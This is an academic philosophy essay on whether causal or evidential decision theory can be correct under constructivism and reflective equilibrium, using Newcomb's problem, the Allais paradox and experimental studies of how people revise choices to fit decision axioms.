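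Few people are certain of error theory. Suppose someone is 90% confident that no decision rule is correct, 9% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT. If no rule is correct, nothing counts in favour of either choice, so the 90% adds nothing to either side. The other 10% gives 0.09 × $1,000 = $90 in favour of taking both boxes and 0.01 × $979,000 = $9,790 in favour of taking one, the same ratio as before. If she accepts the wager's way of weighing theories, her doubts about whether any rule is correct don't affect her choice unless she is certain that none is.

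## Can correctness be what follows from an agent's own standpoint?

Unlike expressivists, constructivists think that someone who calls CDT correct is describing a fact, but one that depends on the agent who has to choose. On their view, an agent ought to take both boxes if doing so follows from her own values, plans and judgements about reasons. If that is right, there can be an answer to whether she ought to take both boxes, and she can get it wrong, even if there are no mind-independent normative facts.

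### From Rawls to reasons in general

The word "constructivism" entered moral theory with John Rawls's 1980 lectures on Kant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011). Rawls wanted a kind of objectivity that would help people who disagree about values but have to agree on what to do. Southwood's *Constructivism About Reasons* explains the idea with Rawls's example of gambling. If people make a series of fair bets, any resulting distribution of money is fair, because no separate standard determines who should have won. Rawls treated justice similarly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, he held that the principles of justice are those that free and equal citizens would agree to if they didn't know who they were or what they deeply cared about.

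Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, argues that Rawls's imagined agreement is a device for working out what follows from a standpoint that values freedom and equality, and that the procedure itself isn't essential. On this reading, Rawls's constructivism is *restricted*, because it derives one kind of normative truth from others that it takes for granted. T. M. Scanlon's constructivism is also restricted, because he derives truths about right and wrong from truths about reasons, and he is a realist about reasons.

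A restricted constructivist about decision rules might start from the claim that rationality shouldn't be a handicap and derive one-boxing from it, but she would still have to explain what makes that claim true. A *thoroughgoing* constructivist takes no normative truths for granted and tries to derive them all from what agents value. Anyone who wants constructivism to replace realism needs the thoroughgoing version.

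### Withstanding scrutiny

In a 2008 paper that Guardo quotes, Street gives a definition on which a fact is a reason for an agent to do something when the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgements about reasons. The only standards used in this scrutiny are constitutive ones, which a state of mind must meet to count as valuing at all.

Suppose a man says that he has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that he can only do so by buying a plane ticket, and that he has no reason to buy one. Street thinks that he doesn't really judge that he has to get to Rome, or doesn't really judge that he has no reason to buy the ticket, rather than that he has made a mistake about his reasons. She compares him to a person without a child, who isn't failing at parenthood because she isn't a parent.

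People can still be wrong about their reasons. The man has a reason to fly even if he hasn't realised that flying is the only way to arrive in time. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* quotes Street's explanation that by judging that he has to be there, he has also committed himself to the means, whatever they may be.

Two judgements can also conflict without the agent knowing it. The course handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) describes Beth, who thinks she has conclusive reason to eat the chili in front of her and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She has a fatal peanut allergy, and the chili contains peanuts. Street settles such conflicts by asking which judgement is more deeply the agent's own, which depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her other judgements. If Beth is like most people, the judgement about staying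 alive is more deeply her own, so she ought to leave the chili even though she sincerely believes she ought to eat it.

*Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco, 2018) retells an example in which Street compares this with baseball. Derek Jeter slides into second base before a fielder catches the ball. Street thinks he is safe because that follows from the rules of baseball and what happened on the field, not because an ideal umpire would call him safe. Umpires try to work out what follows, and they can get it wrong. Similarly, an agent's reasons follow from her values and the facts, and she can misjudge them. This distinguishes constructivism from theories on which a person's reasons depend on what an idealised observer would want for her.

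### Ann and the calculator

In Street's example, Ann values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Street holds that "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" follows from Ann's own point of view. Schwartz and Velasco disagree, because Ann deliberates about grass and calculators, not about herself or her reasons. She starts from a plan to count blades of grass and a belief that a calculator would help, and from these follows another plan, "to buy a calculator". One could derive the sentence about Ann's reasons by describing her values from the outside and adding a theory of what valuing involves. But that would be theoretical reasoning about Ann, and constructivists wanted normative truth to come from practical reasoning.

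Schwartz and Velasco therefore propose that "S ought to do A" is true if and only if S's plans and beliefs practically entail "to do A". For example, Ann plans to count the grass, and she believes that she can't do it without a calculator and that she can buy one. The word "ought" doesn't appear in her reasoning, but describes how its parts are related. Schwartz and Velasco compare this with ordinary logic, in which premises can entail a conclusion without the word "entails" appearing in either.

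Schwartz and Velasco sketch two ways to define practical entailment. One uses rules of inference, such as a rule that if we have an end and believe some means is necessary for it, we may infer a plan to take that means. The other uses possible worlds. A set of attitudes entails "to do A" if the agent does A in every world where all the beliefs in the set are true and the agent carries out all the plans in it. In every world where Ann needs a calculator to count the grass, and does count it, she buys a calculator. So she ought to buy one, whether or not she sees this.

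Schwartz and Velasco acknowledge Gibbard's influence, and their possible worlds and plans resemble his. But for an expressivist, someone who says that Ann ought to buy a calculator is taking a stand in favour of her buying it. For Schwartz and Velasco, the speaker is only claiming that this follows from Ann's attitudes, and may think that counting grass is a waste of her life.

Their definition also differs from Street's by using the agent's beliefs instead of the facts. Beth doesn't believe there are peanuts in the chili, so her attitudes don't entail leaving it. Their account therefore fits decision theory better, since decision theory is about what an agent ought to do given what she believes.

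### The ranking function

An agent's attitudes rarely entail a single course of action. Suppose a traveller wants to get to Amarillo, which is far away. She could walk, hitchhike, take the bus or drive, so getting there doesn't require any particular one of these. But she also cares about convenience and safety, and driving is the best option overall.

To handle such cases, Schwartz and Velasco add a ranking function, which uses the agent's attitudes to order a list of options. It might, for example, rank them by how many of her strong values they satisfy. She then ought to do whatever is part of every top-ranked option. If driving comes first, she ought to drive north, and it is false that she ought to walk north. If two options tie for first place, she ought to take one or the other, but neither in particular.

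They insist that some rough ranking function is implicit in deliberation, and that it is independent of the values it ranks. The independence requirement comes from the comparison with logic. The conclusions we can draw depend on our premises, but whether a conclusion follows from given premises doesn't depend on whether we accept them. Without it, an agent might make any conclusion follow from her values simply by valuing the inference.

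The ranking function is in effect a decision rule, since the rule selects the options that the function ranks first. Schwartz and Velasco therefore explain what makes an *act* correct relative to a rule. CDT and EDT provide different ranking functions, and the definition of "ought" works equally well with either. A constructivist still has to explain what makes one of these functions the correct one.

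### An agent who only wants money

Suppose that the agent in Newcomb's problem wants money, knows how the boxes and the predictor work, and has no view on whether to go by the effects of her choice or by what it is evidence for. If she plans to get the million, her standpoint entails that she ought to take the closed box, because she takes it in every world where she gets the million. But her standpoint doesn't entail that she should also take the open box, or that she shouldn't, because in some of those worlds she takes only the closed box, and in others the predictor makes a mistake and she takes both.

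A ranking function would settle the matter, but the answer depends on which function is used. CDT's function ranks taking both boxes $1,000 above taking one, while EDT's ranks taking one box $979,000 above taking both. Counting how many of her values each option satisfies doesn't help, because she has only one value and doesn't know which option will satisfy it better.

Street's definition gives the stranger result that "I ought to take one box" and "I ought to take both" are both correct judgements for this agent. Walden (2018) points out in *Practical Reason Not as Such* that Street counts a judgement as correct unless the agent's other judgements show it to be mistaken. Nothing else this agent thinks counts against either judgement.

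Other people who face the problem find both arguments convincing, so they hold conflicting views. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* discusses someone who judges, in full awareness, that she ought to have the soup and not the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad and not the soup. According to Street, judgements that conflict so directly aren't genuine judgements, so they create no reasons. The person then seems to have no reason to eat either dish, which is hard to believe. Even if she also judges that she ought to have lunch, this doesn't give her a reason to have either dish, because Street's standard covers only *necessary* means, and neither dish is necessary for having lunch. Extending the standard to sufficient means would give a hungry person a reason to kill herself, since that would also end her hunger.

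Conflicting plans create the opposite problem for Schwartz and Velasco's definition. If no world satisfies all of someone's plans, then for any act A, it is trivially true that she does A in every world that satisfies them. Taken literally, the definition implies that she ought to do everything.

If the agent believes that the predictor *never* makes mistakes, the test that uses possible worlds does settle Newcomb's problem. In every world where her beliefs are true and she gets the million, she takes one box, so that is what she ought to do. But the test doesn't distinguish what brings about the million from what merely accompanies it. Suppose someone plans to drive to Amarillo and believes that this will wear down her tyres. In every world where her belief is true and she carries out her plan, she wears down her tyres, so by the same test she ought to wear them down. The version that uses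 rules of inference avoids this problem because it concerns means. But one-boxers and two-boxers can still disagree about whether leaving the open box is a means to getting the million.

The same ambiguity affects what Schwartz and Velasco say about reasons, which are weaker than "oughts". They propose that an agent has a reason to do something if doing it makes something she values more probable, and they set aside what kind of probability this is. If our agent is 50% confident that the million is there, learning that she will take one box would make her 99% confident. In this evidential sense, taking one box makes the million more probable, so she has a reason to do it. But her choice doesn't affect what is in the box, so in the causal sense she has no such reason.

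### Can her own view of the rules settle it?

Constructivism works much better for an agent who has a view. Suppose she plans to choose whatever has the best effects, and believes that taking both boxes has the best effects. Her plan and her belief together entail a plan to take both boxes, without any ranking function. CDT is then correct for her in a clear sense, because she is committed to it.

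But once her plans conflict and we need to rank her options, her commitment to CDT becomes one value among others. Suppose the ranking function is EDT's, and she would give up $50,000 to choose as CDT recommends. Under EDT's function, taking both boxes is then worth $61,000 and taking one box is worth $990,000, so she ought to take one box even though she endorses CDT. She can't reply that her endorsement makes CDT's function the right one for her, because Schwartz and Velasco require the function to be independent of her values.

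If the ranking function is the same for everyone, whatever they think, then the link between an agent's attitudes and what she ought to do is mind-independent, as a realist about rationality believes. *Applications in Metaethics* raises a related problem for Street. If an agent's reasons depend on her attitudes, the fact that they do seems to be normative too. To avoid realism, Street has to say that this further fact also depends on attitudes, and so on without end. The handout suggests, as a partial answer, that a single attitude might support many of these facts.

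Alternatively, each agent's ranking function might be implicit in how she deliberates. Schwartz and Velasco admit that this function will probably not be very precise. The imprecision doesn't matter in the road to Amarillo example, where CDT and EDT agree. But in Newcomb's problem, a function too imprecise to distinguish effects from evidence gives no answer.

Walden offers a way to fill such gaps. In his example, Igor lives in a culture of honour and someone has insulted him. Igor seems to have a reason to challenge the man to a duel, but he doesn't need a duel to save his honour. He could instead persuade his community to give up duelling, or find a clever way to humiliate his enemy. We could try to show that the duel is best by assuming that Igor has an attitude towards every alternative and calculating expected values. Walden doubts that Igor has all these attitudes, and notes that his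 reason is obvious to him without any calculation. Walden proposes instead that Igor's culture has shaped which options he can seriously consider, and that the duel is necessary among those options. Igor's reasons therefore depend partly on a way of thinking that isn't one of his values and that other reasoners needn't share.

A constructivist could use this idea to explain where a ranking function comes from. For example, a woman who has learned to treat whatever is already in a box as fixed might never seriously consider leaving $1,000 behind. Taking both boxes would then be correct for her, and the explanation wouldn't appeal to her values. But many people find both options in Newcomb's problem worth considering, so their habits of thought don't determine which ranking function is correct for them. A habit can also keep someone from noticing a good option, and it seems wrong to conclude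 that she has no reason to take it.

### What could follow from every standpoint?

Constructivists could avoid these difficulties if some decision rule followed from every possible standpoint. Kantian constructivists believe that some norms do follow from every standpoint. The best known of them, Christine Korsgaard, starts from our ability to step back from our desires and ask whether to act on them. When we choose an end, she argues, we treat our own rational choice as giving the end its value. We must therefore value our capacity for rational choice, which she calls humanity, and consistency requires us to value it in other people too. She concludes that a Mafioso can't coherently justify the way he lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics reply that humanity could be necessary for anything to have value without being valuable itself.

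Korsgaard also argues that certain principles are constitutive of agency, much as providing shelter is constitutive of being a house. On her view, agents make things happen, so they must follow the hypothetical imperative and take the means to their ends. They also govern themselves, so they must follow the categorical imperative and act only on principles they could endorse as universal laws.

CDT and EDT are both hard to derive from these principles. The hypothetical imperative doesn't settle whether leaving the open box is a means to getting the million. The most promising route from agency to CDT seems to be the Kantian argument that, since acting is making things happen, agents have to evaluate acts by what they cause. But an evidentialist who takes one box also makes something happen, and in ordinary life she takes the means to her ends as reliably as anyone. A Kantian would have to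 show that she isn't really an agent, not just that she is an agent with a bad rule.

The categorical imperative permits two-boxing, even though nearly everyone would become a millionaire if everyone took one box, and nearly everyone would get only $1,000 if everyone took both. The test is whether a principle could be a universal law, not how much money it would bring if it were. Two-boxing passes because, even if everyone did it, each person would still get $1,000 more than by leaving the open box. Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, requires that other people be able to follow our reasoning, and they can follow the reasoning behind both rules.

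Kantians have more to say about Twinky and her clone, who both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. They could argue that two people who respect each other would reject a principle of confessing. But this may only show that the prisoners ought to care about each other, and if Twinky cares about her clone, she stays silent even if she follows CDT.

Humean constructivists such as Street deny that any substantive values follow from every agent's standpoint. Street accepts that there could be an ideally coherent Caligula who values torturing people for fun, and that he would have conclusive reason to do it. She takes a similar view of a character invented by Parfit, who cares about all his pleasures and pains except those on future Tuesdays. This character would choose an agonising operation on a future Tuesday over a little pain on another day.

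*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one of Street's two interpretations of the case, in which the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets the operation, so his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. But if he remains coherently and knowingly indifferent to pain on Tuesdays, Humeans conclude that he has no reason to avoid that pain.

The Humean's universal standards, as Walden lists them, are roughly the laws of logic plus the requirement to take the necessary means to one's ends. They exclude someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to take both boxes but no reason to pick up the open one. They don't mention probability, so they don't settle how to weigh risks or whether to choose by effects or by evidence. A causalist and an evidentialist can both be coherent, and a different rule would be correct for each. If someone follows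 CDT on most days and EDT on Tuesdays, and her other commitments fit this policy, a Humean has to accept that it is the correct rule for her. Southwood doubts that even the Humean's short list is constitutive of valuing, because we can easily imagine people who have values and sometimes fail to take the means to their ends.

### Relativism

Critics object that this is relativism, and Street agrees that normative claims are true only relative to a standpoint. But the relevant standpoint is that of the agent who has to choose, not of whoever is discussing her. When a one-boxer and a two-boxer argue about what she ought to do, both are talking about what follows from *her* commitments, so they can genuinely disagree. If her commitments settle the question, one of them is right. If she only wants money, her commitments don't settle it, and both are wrong to claim that her standpoint supports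 their side. If "CDT is correct" means that it is correct for every possible agent, a Humean should say that this claim and the same claim about EDT are both false.

Street also denies that values lose their force if they depend on contingent facts about us, since love is contingent and people still find it compelling. Michael Bratman objects that love's power to move us is different from its authority over us. His distinction also applies to decision rules, because a person may be unable to stop thinking like a causalist and still wonder whether she should think that way.

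Southwood raises a different objection. Suppose I intend to kill you and believe that I can do so only by putting arsenic in your coffee. Rationality may require me to intend to put it there, but that hardly gives me a reason to. Humeans accept that I have such a reason, a view Southwood considers hopeless. He suggests starting with reasons that are explicitly relative to a standpoint and using them to explain reasons that are not. Decision theorists can easily accept this, because they already ask what a poisoner ought to do given his aims without implying that he has any reason to have those aims.

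### Is constructivism itself true only from some standpoints?

Street has claimed that one conclusion, constructivism itself, does follow from every standpoint. She bases this on her evolutionary argument against realism, which she thinks is sound from every standpoint. Guardo argues that she can't consistently say this, because she is also a constructivist about reasons for belief. If those reasons depend on the believer's standpoint, some possible believer will lack the reasons the argument relies on.

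He imagines Shannon, who usually draws the conclusions that her beliefs make likely, but thinks she shouldn't when a conclusion would make her severely depressed. The sceptical conclusion that Street uses against realists would have that effect on her. Shannon might also reject the usual criteria for choosing between scientific theories. She would be very odd, but she would still have beliefs, and Street's argument wouldn't give her a reason to abandon realism.

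This matters because of an argument that constructivism is trivial. If judgements about reasons are true only relative to a standpoint, and constructivism is a judgement about reasons, then so is constructivism. Realists could then say it is false relative to their own standpoint and ignore it.

Guardo has two replies. The first is that actual realists, unlike Shannon, accept the assumptions Street's argument depends on. The second, which he prefers, is that constructivism isn't a judgement about reasons in the relevant sense, because it isn't about what a particular agent has reason to do. Constructivism does affect which judgements of that kind are true, but so do many ordinary facts. For example, the fact that Guardo likes chocolate gave him a reason to eat some cookies one morning, but that fact isn't a judgement about reasons.

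The second reply seems right about constructivism, but it doesn't extend to decision rules. "CDT is correct" *is* a claim about what agents ought to do, so constructivists have to treat it as relative to a standpoint. It is less clear how they should treat the choice of a ranking function. If this choice is part of the theory of what "ought" means, the same function applies to everyone, and choosing CDT's would make two-boxing correct for anyone who cares only about money, whatever she thinks of CDT. If the choice depends on each agent's standpoint, constructivists have to explain how a ranking function follows from an agent's attitudes without already using one.

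### Does the account smuggle in norms?

R. Jay Wallace asks what gives the rules of reasoning authority over an agent if her reasons are whatever follows from her values by those rules. Schwartz and Velasco answer that facts about practical entailment aren't normative. For example, the claim that Ann buys a calculator in every world where her beliefs are true and her plans succeed isn't a claim about what anyone ought to do. Whether or not this explains the authority of the means-end rule, it seems to avoid assuming a norm when the agent's attitudes leave her only one option.

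Schwartz and Velasco think the same answer works for ranking options, but it is less convincing there. CDT's function ranks taking both boxes first, and EDT's ranks taking one box first. These are non-normative facts, and one-boxers and two-boxers accept both. If "ought" refers to one of the rankings, someone has to say which, and the two sides disagree about that for the same reasons as before.

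*Applications in Metaethics* finds an implicit normative assumption even in the simplest cases. Suppose Alan judges that Bea has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and that flying is the only way. By Alan's lights, Bea has a reason to fly, but his opinion obviously doesn't give her one. To get from what follows by someone's lights to what Bea has reason to do, Street needs the additional claim that an agent's *own* judgements determine her reasons. The handout treats this claim as substantive and normative.

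The handout raises the same objection to Street's treatment of Beth's chili. Street says that she isn't relying on a value when she gives priority to Beth's deepest judgements, because the question is about Beth's reasons, and Beth is in an important sense to be identified with what she values most strongly and centrally. The handout replies that it is a further normative assumption that Beth's reasons depend on who she is in this sense. Street's appeal to depth is also at most part of a decision rule. It settles which of two conflicting judgements takes priority, but not how to choose when we are unsure what will happen.

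Southwood argues that the obvious accounts of the standards of reasoning each turn constructivism into one of its rivals. If the standards are social conventions, constructivism is a form of naturalism. If they are irreducible requirements, it is a form of non-natural realism, and if talk about them expresses attitudes, it is a form of expressivism. Street answers that the standards are constitutive of valuing, but the ones she identifies don't include CDT or EDT. Southwood instead suggests, while admitting that this is a very big "if", that standards of correct reasoning are truths about "the thing to do", meaning the answer to the question at issue in practical reasoning. Even if he is right, the agent in front of the two boxes is already asking what to do and would still need to find out which ranking function gives the answer.

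## Do people's own values and judgements pick out one rule?

An agent who doesn't know which rule her standpoint supports can test the candidates against her judgements about particular choices. When a rule conflicts with one of these judgements, she revises whichever she is more willing to give up. Decision theorists often argue this way, and the method doesn't seem to need any mind-independent normative facts.

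### Goodman's account

Nelson Goodman described the method in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he asked what justifies the rules of logic. He answered that we amend a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it violates a rule we are unwilling to amend. This is circular, because the rules and inferences justify each other. Goodman thought the circle was harmless, since agreement between the two was all the justification either needed. John Rawls later used the method for principles of justice, and called the state in which rules and judgements agree "reflective equilibrium".

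Street similarly tests a judgement by whether it withstands scrutiny from the agent's other judgements, but she holds the standards of scrutiny fixed, while Goodman lets us revise everything. A realist can also use Goodman's method to detect facts that hold regardless of where anyone's reflection ends. For someone who thinks there are no such facts, a rule may be correct only in the sense that it is in equilibrium with the agent's judgements. It then matters a great deal whether reflection leads to one rule or several.

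### The Allais choices

The best-known test of expected utility by this method comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who confronted leading decision theorists with it around the time of a 1952 conference in Paris. Weber, in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, gives the usual payoffs. They are easiest to compare as a lottery with 100 tickets, from which the agent draws one:

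| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them a millionaire for certain. They also choose D over C, because a 10% chance of winning is hardly worse than an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large.

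But A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. If you cover up the last column, the two choices are identical. To see the conflict with expected utility, write u(1) for the utility of $1 million, and so on. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must have:

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0). If she also prefers D to C, she must have:

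0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1), which contradicts the first result. So no utilities for the three prizes fit both of her choices.

Goodman's method requires her to remove the conflict but doesn't specify how. Leonard Savage made the same pair of choices when he first saw the problem, even though his sure-thing principle forbids it. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that he then convinced himself that he had made an error. He kept his preference for A and decided that he should also prefer C to D.

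He could have amended the rule instead. The risk-averse theory that Russell's Rita took seriously squares the probability of winning. With several prizes, a theory of this kind starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2:

- A: 1² × 1 = 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
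- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

This rule selects A and D. Someone who adopts it has made her rule and choices agree as well as Savage did, but her rule is different from his.

She might even keep both choices and expected utility. If she chose B and drew ticket 1, she would know that she had given up a guaranteed million, which might feel much worse than drawing the same ticket after choosing D. The two $0 entries for ticket 1 would then be different outcomes with different utilities, and her choices would no longer contradict expected utility. But if we can always redescribe outcomes like this, hardly any choices will conflict with expected utility, and we can no longer use our judgements about cases to test it.

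### What people accept when they think about it

Allais believed experiments could help settle what is rational. According to Mongin (2019), Allais wanted to identify reasonable people and see what they chose, and the people he asked were mostly decision theorists. Mongin prefers to select people through the experiment itself, by checking whose choices match the general rules they endorse after reflection. Several early experiments came close to this.

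In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave 38 business people a version of Allais's choices. They then read two written answers, supposedly from other participants. One defended choices that followed expected utility, and the other defended the Allais choices by appealing to the value of certainty. Participants said which answer they preferred and why, repeated the process twice with small variations, and finally discussed their choices with MacCrimmon. After these discussions, they had moved towards expected utility. But they may have taken his explanations as advice, and he didn't report how many of those who moved had made their choices consistent with their reasons.

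Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky therefore dropped the interview in 1974. Each of 29 people made the choices, read an argument against what they had chosen, and chose again. Seventeen ended with the Allais choices. In a second experiment, 39 other people rated the arguments before choosing. They tended to rate the argument for the Allais choices higher, but then mostly chose in line with expected utility. Ratings and choices also differed in a 1979 study by MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson. Ten of their 19 subjects made choices that fitted the expected-utility rules for problems like Allais's, yet on average these ten rated those rules lower than a rule of preferring certainty.

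These samples were small, and Slovic and Tversky's gambles were hypothetical. Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment with 147 people and real payments. Before reading an argument, 60 people violated the sure-thing principle, and afterwards 61 did. The arguments changed people's minds in both directions, as 32 people stopped violating the principle and 33 started. Of the 61 who violated it at the end, 50 did so in the way Allais thought reasonable.

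### Choosing the axioms first

The people in these experiments heard arguments about particular gambles, but nobody asked them beforehand which general rules they wanted to follow. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 laboratory subjects about six axioms, drawn as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unspecified gambles. For each axiom, subjects could let the axiom determine their choice or choose for themselves, and real money depended on the answer. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each axiom, to catch people who would agree to anything. Under the reverse of transitivity, for instance, if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A.

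About 85% selected a typical axiom and about 10% its reverse. The subjects then chose between gambles that tend to provoke violations. Wanting to follow an axiom made them no more likely to follow it. Of the 83% who had selected the independence axiom, which rules out the Allais choices, three quarters violated it at least once. Finally, the subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter version about independence online, with 500 people. The main outcomes, as shares of all conflicts, were:

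| | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence, laboratory | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reverse of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck take the 47% to be mistakes by the subjects' own standards. The top row supports Savage's view, but the rows about independence support it much less. Online, people changed their choices to fit independence and its reverse equally often, so at least some of them may have been confused or deferring to whichever rule was on the screen. Among people who scored above average on a test of cognitive reflection, 27% changed their choices to fit independence, while 30% dropped it.

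In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed these data one axiom at a time. They asked whether people were more willing to bring their choices into line with an axiom than with its reverse. This was true only of transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that if you pick an option from three, you should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, with smaller effects.

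This comparison had little chance of detecting a difference for some of the other axioms. "Consistency", for example, requires that if you choose one gamble over another, you always do. People corrected 79% of their violations of this axiom, but there were only seven violations of its reverse for comparison. The null result for independence is harder to dismiss, because the online experiment recorded 471 violations of independence and 216 of its reverse.

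Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design made the axioms look too good. They left out the reversed axioms, which make almost anything beside them seem sensible. They also showed which prizes would come up together, so that people could see what they might regret. All 237 subjects could revise any of their answers, including those that didn't conflict. Only 40% initially endorsed branch independence, the axiom that if two gambles share a prize with the same probability, replacing it in both with the same new prize shouldn't change which gamble you prefer. This is the axiom that the Allais choices violate most directly, and 82% of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects had selected a very similar one. Of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional, meaning that the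 person ended up rejecting the axiom and still violated it.

The experiment behind the 70% used gambles in which regret gives people a reason to violate such axioms, so we can't treat it as an estimate of how often people reject them in general. A different presentation can produce the opposite result. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) broke conflicts with expected utility into steps small enough to seem self-evident, and on average people revised their choices to fit the independence axiom. It is hard to say which presentation is neutral. Drawing attention to regret might distract people from the structure of the choice or remind them of something they care about. If both presentations lead to a stable agreement between rules and choices, Goodman's method gives us no reason to prefer either result.

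Even if everyone accepted all of these axioms, we still wouldn't know whether to follow CDT or EDT, because the axioms take probabilities as given and the two theories use different ones.

### Philosophers on Newcomb's problem

In the most recent PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2020, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31% towards taking one. Most of the others took neither side. Specialists were less evenly divided in the 2009 survey, where roughly six in ten decision theorists favoured two boxes and about a quarter favoured one. The survey question was about a case, not a rule, so the results don't show how many people accept CDT or EDT. Someone who follows functional decision theory takes one box without accepting EDT, and an evidentialist convinced by Eells takes both.

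Disagreement among informed people doesn't prove that there is no single answer. One side may be making a mistake that it would correct after longer reflection, and nobody can be sure that their own views have reached equilibrium. But these people know the arguments on both sides, and neither side has found an error that the other will admit to. It seems at least as likely that they weigh the same considerations differently, and that many of them would not change their minds after more reflection. A realist could still say that one group is wrong, but if correctness is only a matter of being in equilibrium, each group may have a rule that is correct for its members.

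One person's judgements can also be divided. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick observed that people tend to change their answer when the amount in the open box changes. Many two-boxers would leave the open box if it held only $1, and many one-boxers would take it if it held $900,000. CDT recommends taking both boxes in either case. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, EDT recommends taking only the closed box in either case, since even with $900,000 in the open box, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $910,000 for taking both.

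Nozick proposed giving some weight to each theory. Suppose the open box holds *x* dollars and the agent gives weight *w* to the evidential comparison and 1 − *w* to the causal one. The evidential advantage of taking one box is $980,000 − *x*, and the causal advantage of taking both is *x*. She takes one box when:

*w* × (980,000 − *x*) > (1 − *w*) × *x*

This simplifies to *x* < *w* × 980,000. If she would leave behind up to $490,000, her judgements fit a weight of one half, and if she would leave at most $98,000, they fit one tenth. So someone who trusts her judgements about these cases might reach a mixture of CDT and EDT rather than either one, and someone else might reach a different mixture. A causalist will say that the amount shouldn't matter and that she should give up her judgement about the $1 case, which Goodman's method also allows.

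### The gambler in equilibrium

Agreement between rules and judgements may not be enough for justification, as Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980). Many people commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. Stich and Nisbett suspected that some of them would accept the general rule as well as the individual inferences. They found the rule in a nineteenth-century logic textbook by Henry Coppée, who taught that the longer a face of a die fails to appear, the more likely it becomes. Coppée's rule and his inferences agreed, so Goodman's account absurdly implies that he was justified.

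Stich and Nisbett suggested using the equilibrium of the people we regard as experts. This rules out Coppée's rule, because experts on probability reject it. It works less well for Newcomb's problem, where the experts disagree. Following the majority of specialists would mean taking both boxes, but a committed one-boxer can choose different experts.

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), L. Jonathan Cohen defended ordinary reasoners by comparing reasoning with grammar. Linguists work out the grammar of a language from its speakers' intuitions. Speakers make slips when they are tired or a sentence is long, but it makes no sense to say that their underlying competence is ungrammatical. Cohen thought that theories of good reasoning also rest on ordinary people's intuitions. He concluded that experiments can reveal slips, a lack of education, or mistakes by the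 experimenters, but can't show that ordinary competence is irrational.

The gambler's fallacy may well be a slip of this kind. Before five tosses of a fair coin, the chance of at least one tail is 31/32. After four heads, the chance of a tail on the fifth toss is only 1/2, because four heads and then a tail was as likely as five heads. Someone who has confused these two questions could find the error using principles she already accepts. Coppée would probably have seen his error in this way under Norman Daniels's "wide" reflective equilibrium, in which a person must also consider rival principles and the arguments for them.

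Whether everyone would be corrected is an empirical matter, and the Allais experiments suggest that people often still reject a principle after it has been explained to them. Cohen's critics also doubted that everyone has the same competence. French isn't a mistaken form of English, and if decision rules are like grammars, Cohen's defence applies equally to causalists and evidentialists and gives no reason to expect them to agree.

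Newcomb's problem also differs from the gambling case in that counting outcomes wouldn't settle it, since both sides already agree about how often one-boxers find the million. With Coppée, we can toss coins and count how often a tail follows four heads, and this will show him that he was wrong by a standard he accepts.

### Should verdicts about cases count at all?

DiGiovanni thinks that decision theorists reason backwards when they start from verdicts about cases. Suppose a friend plays a new dice game at a casino because it seems obvious to him that he should. He doesn't know the odds, but he infers from his feeling that the winning outcomes must be fairly likely. He should have formed a view about the odds first. DiGiovanni thinks we make the same mistake if we adopt a decision rule because it gives the answer we wanted in a puzzle.

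He argues that a verdict such as "I should take one box" is only a claim that there are decisive reasons for taking one box. The verdict isn't a further reason, so it adds no support to the existing ones. It can help us discover reasons, but we then have to judge those reasons on their own merits. The same argument applies to reflective equilibrium if verdicts are supposed to support principles directly.

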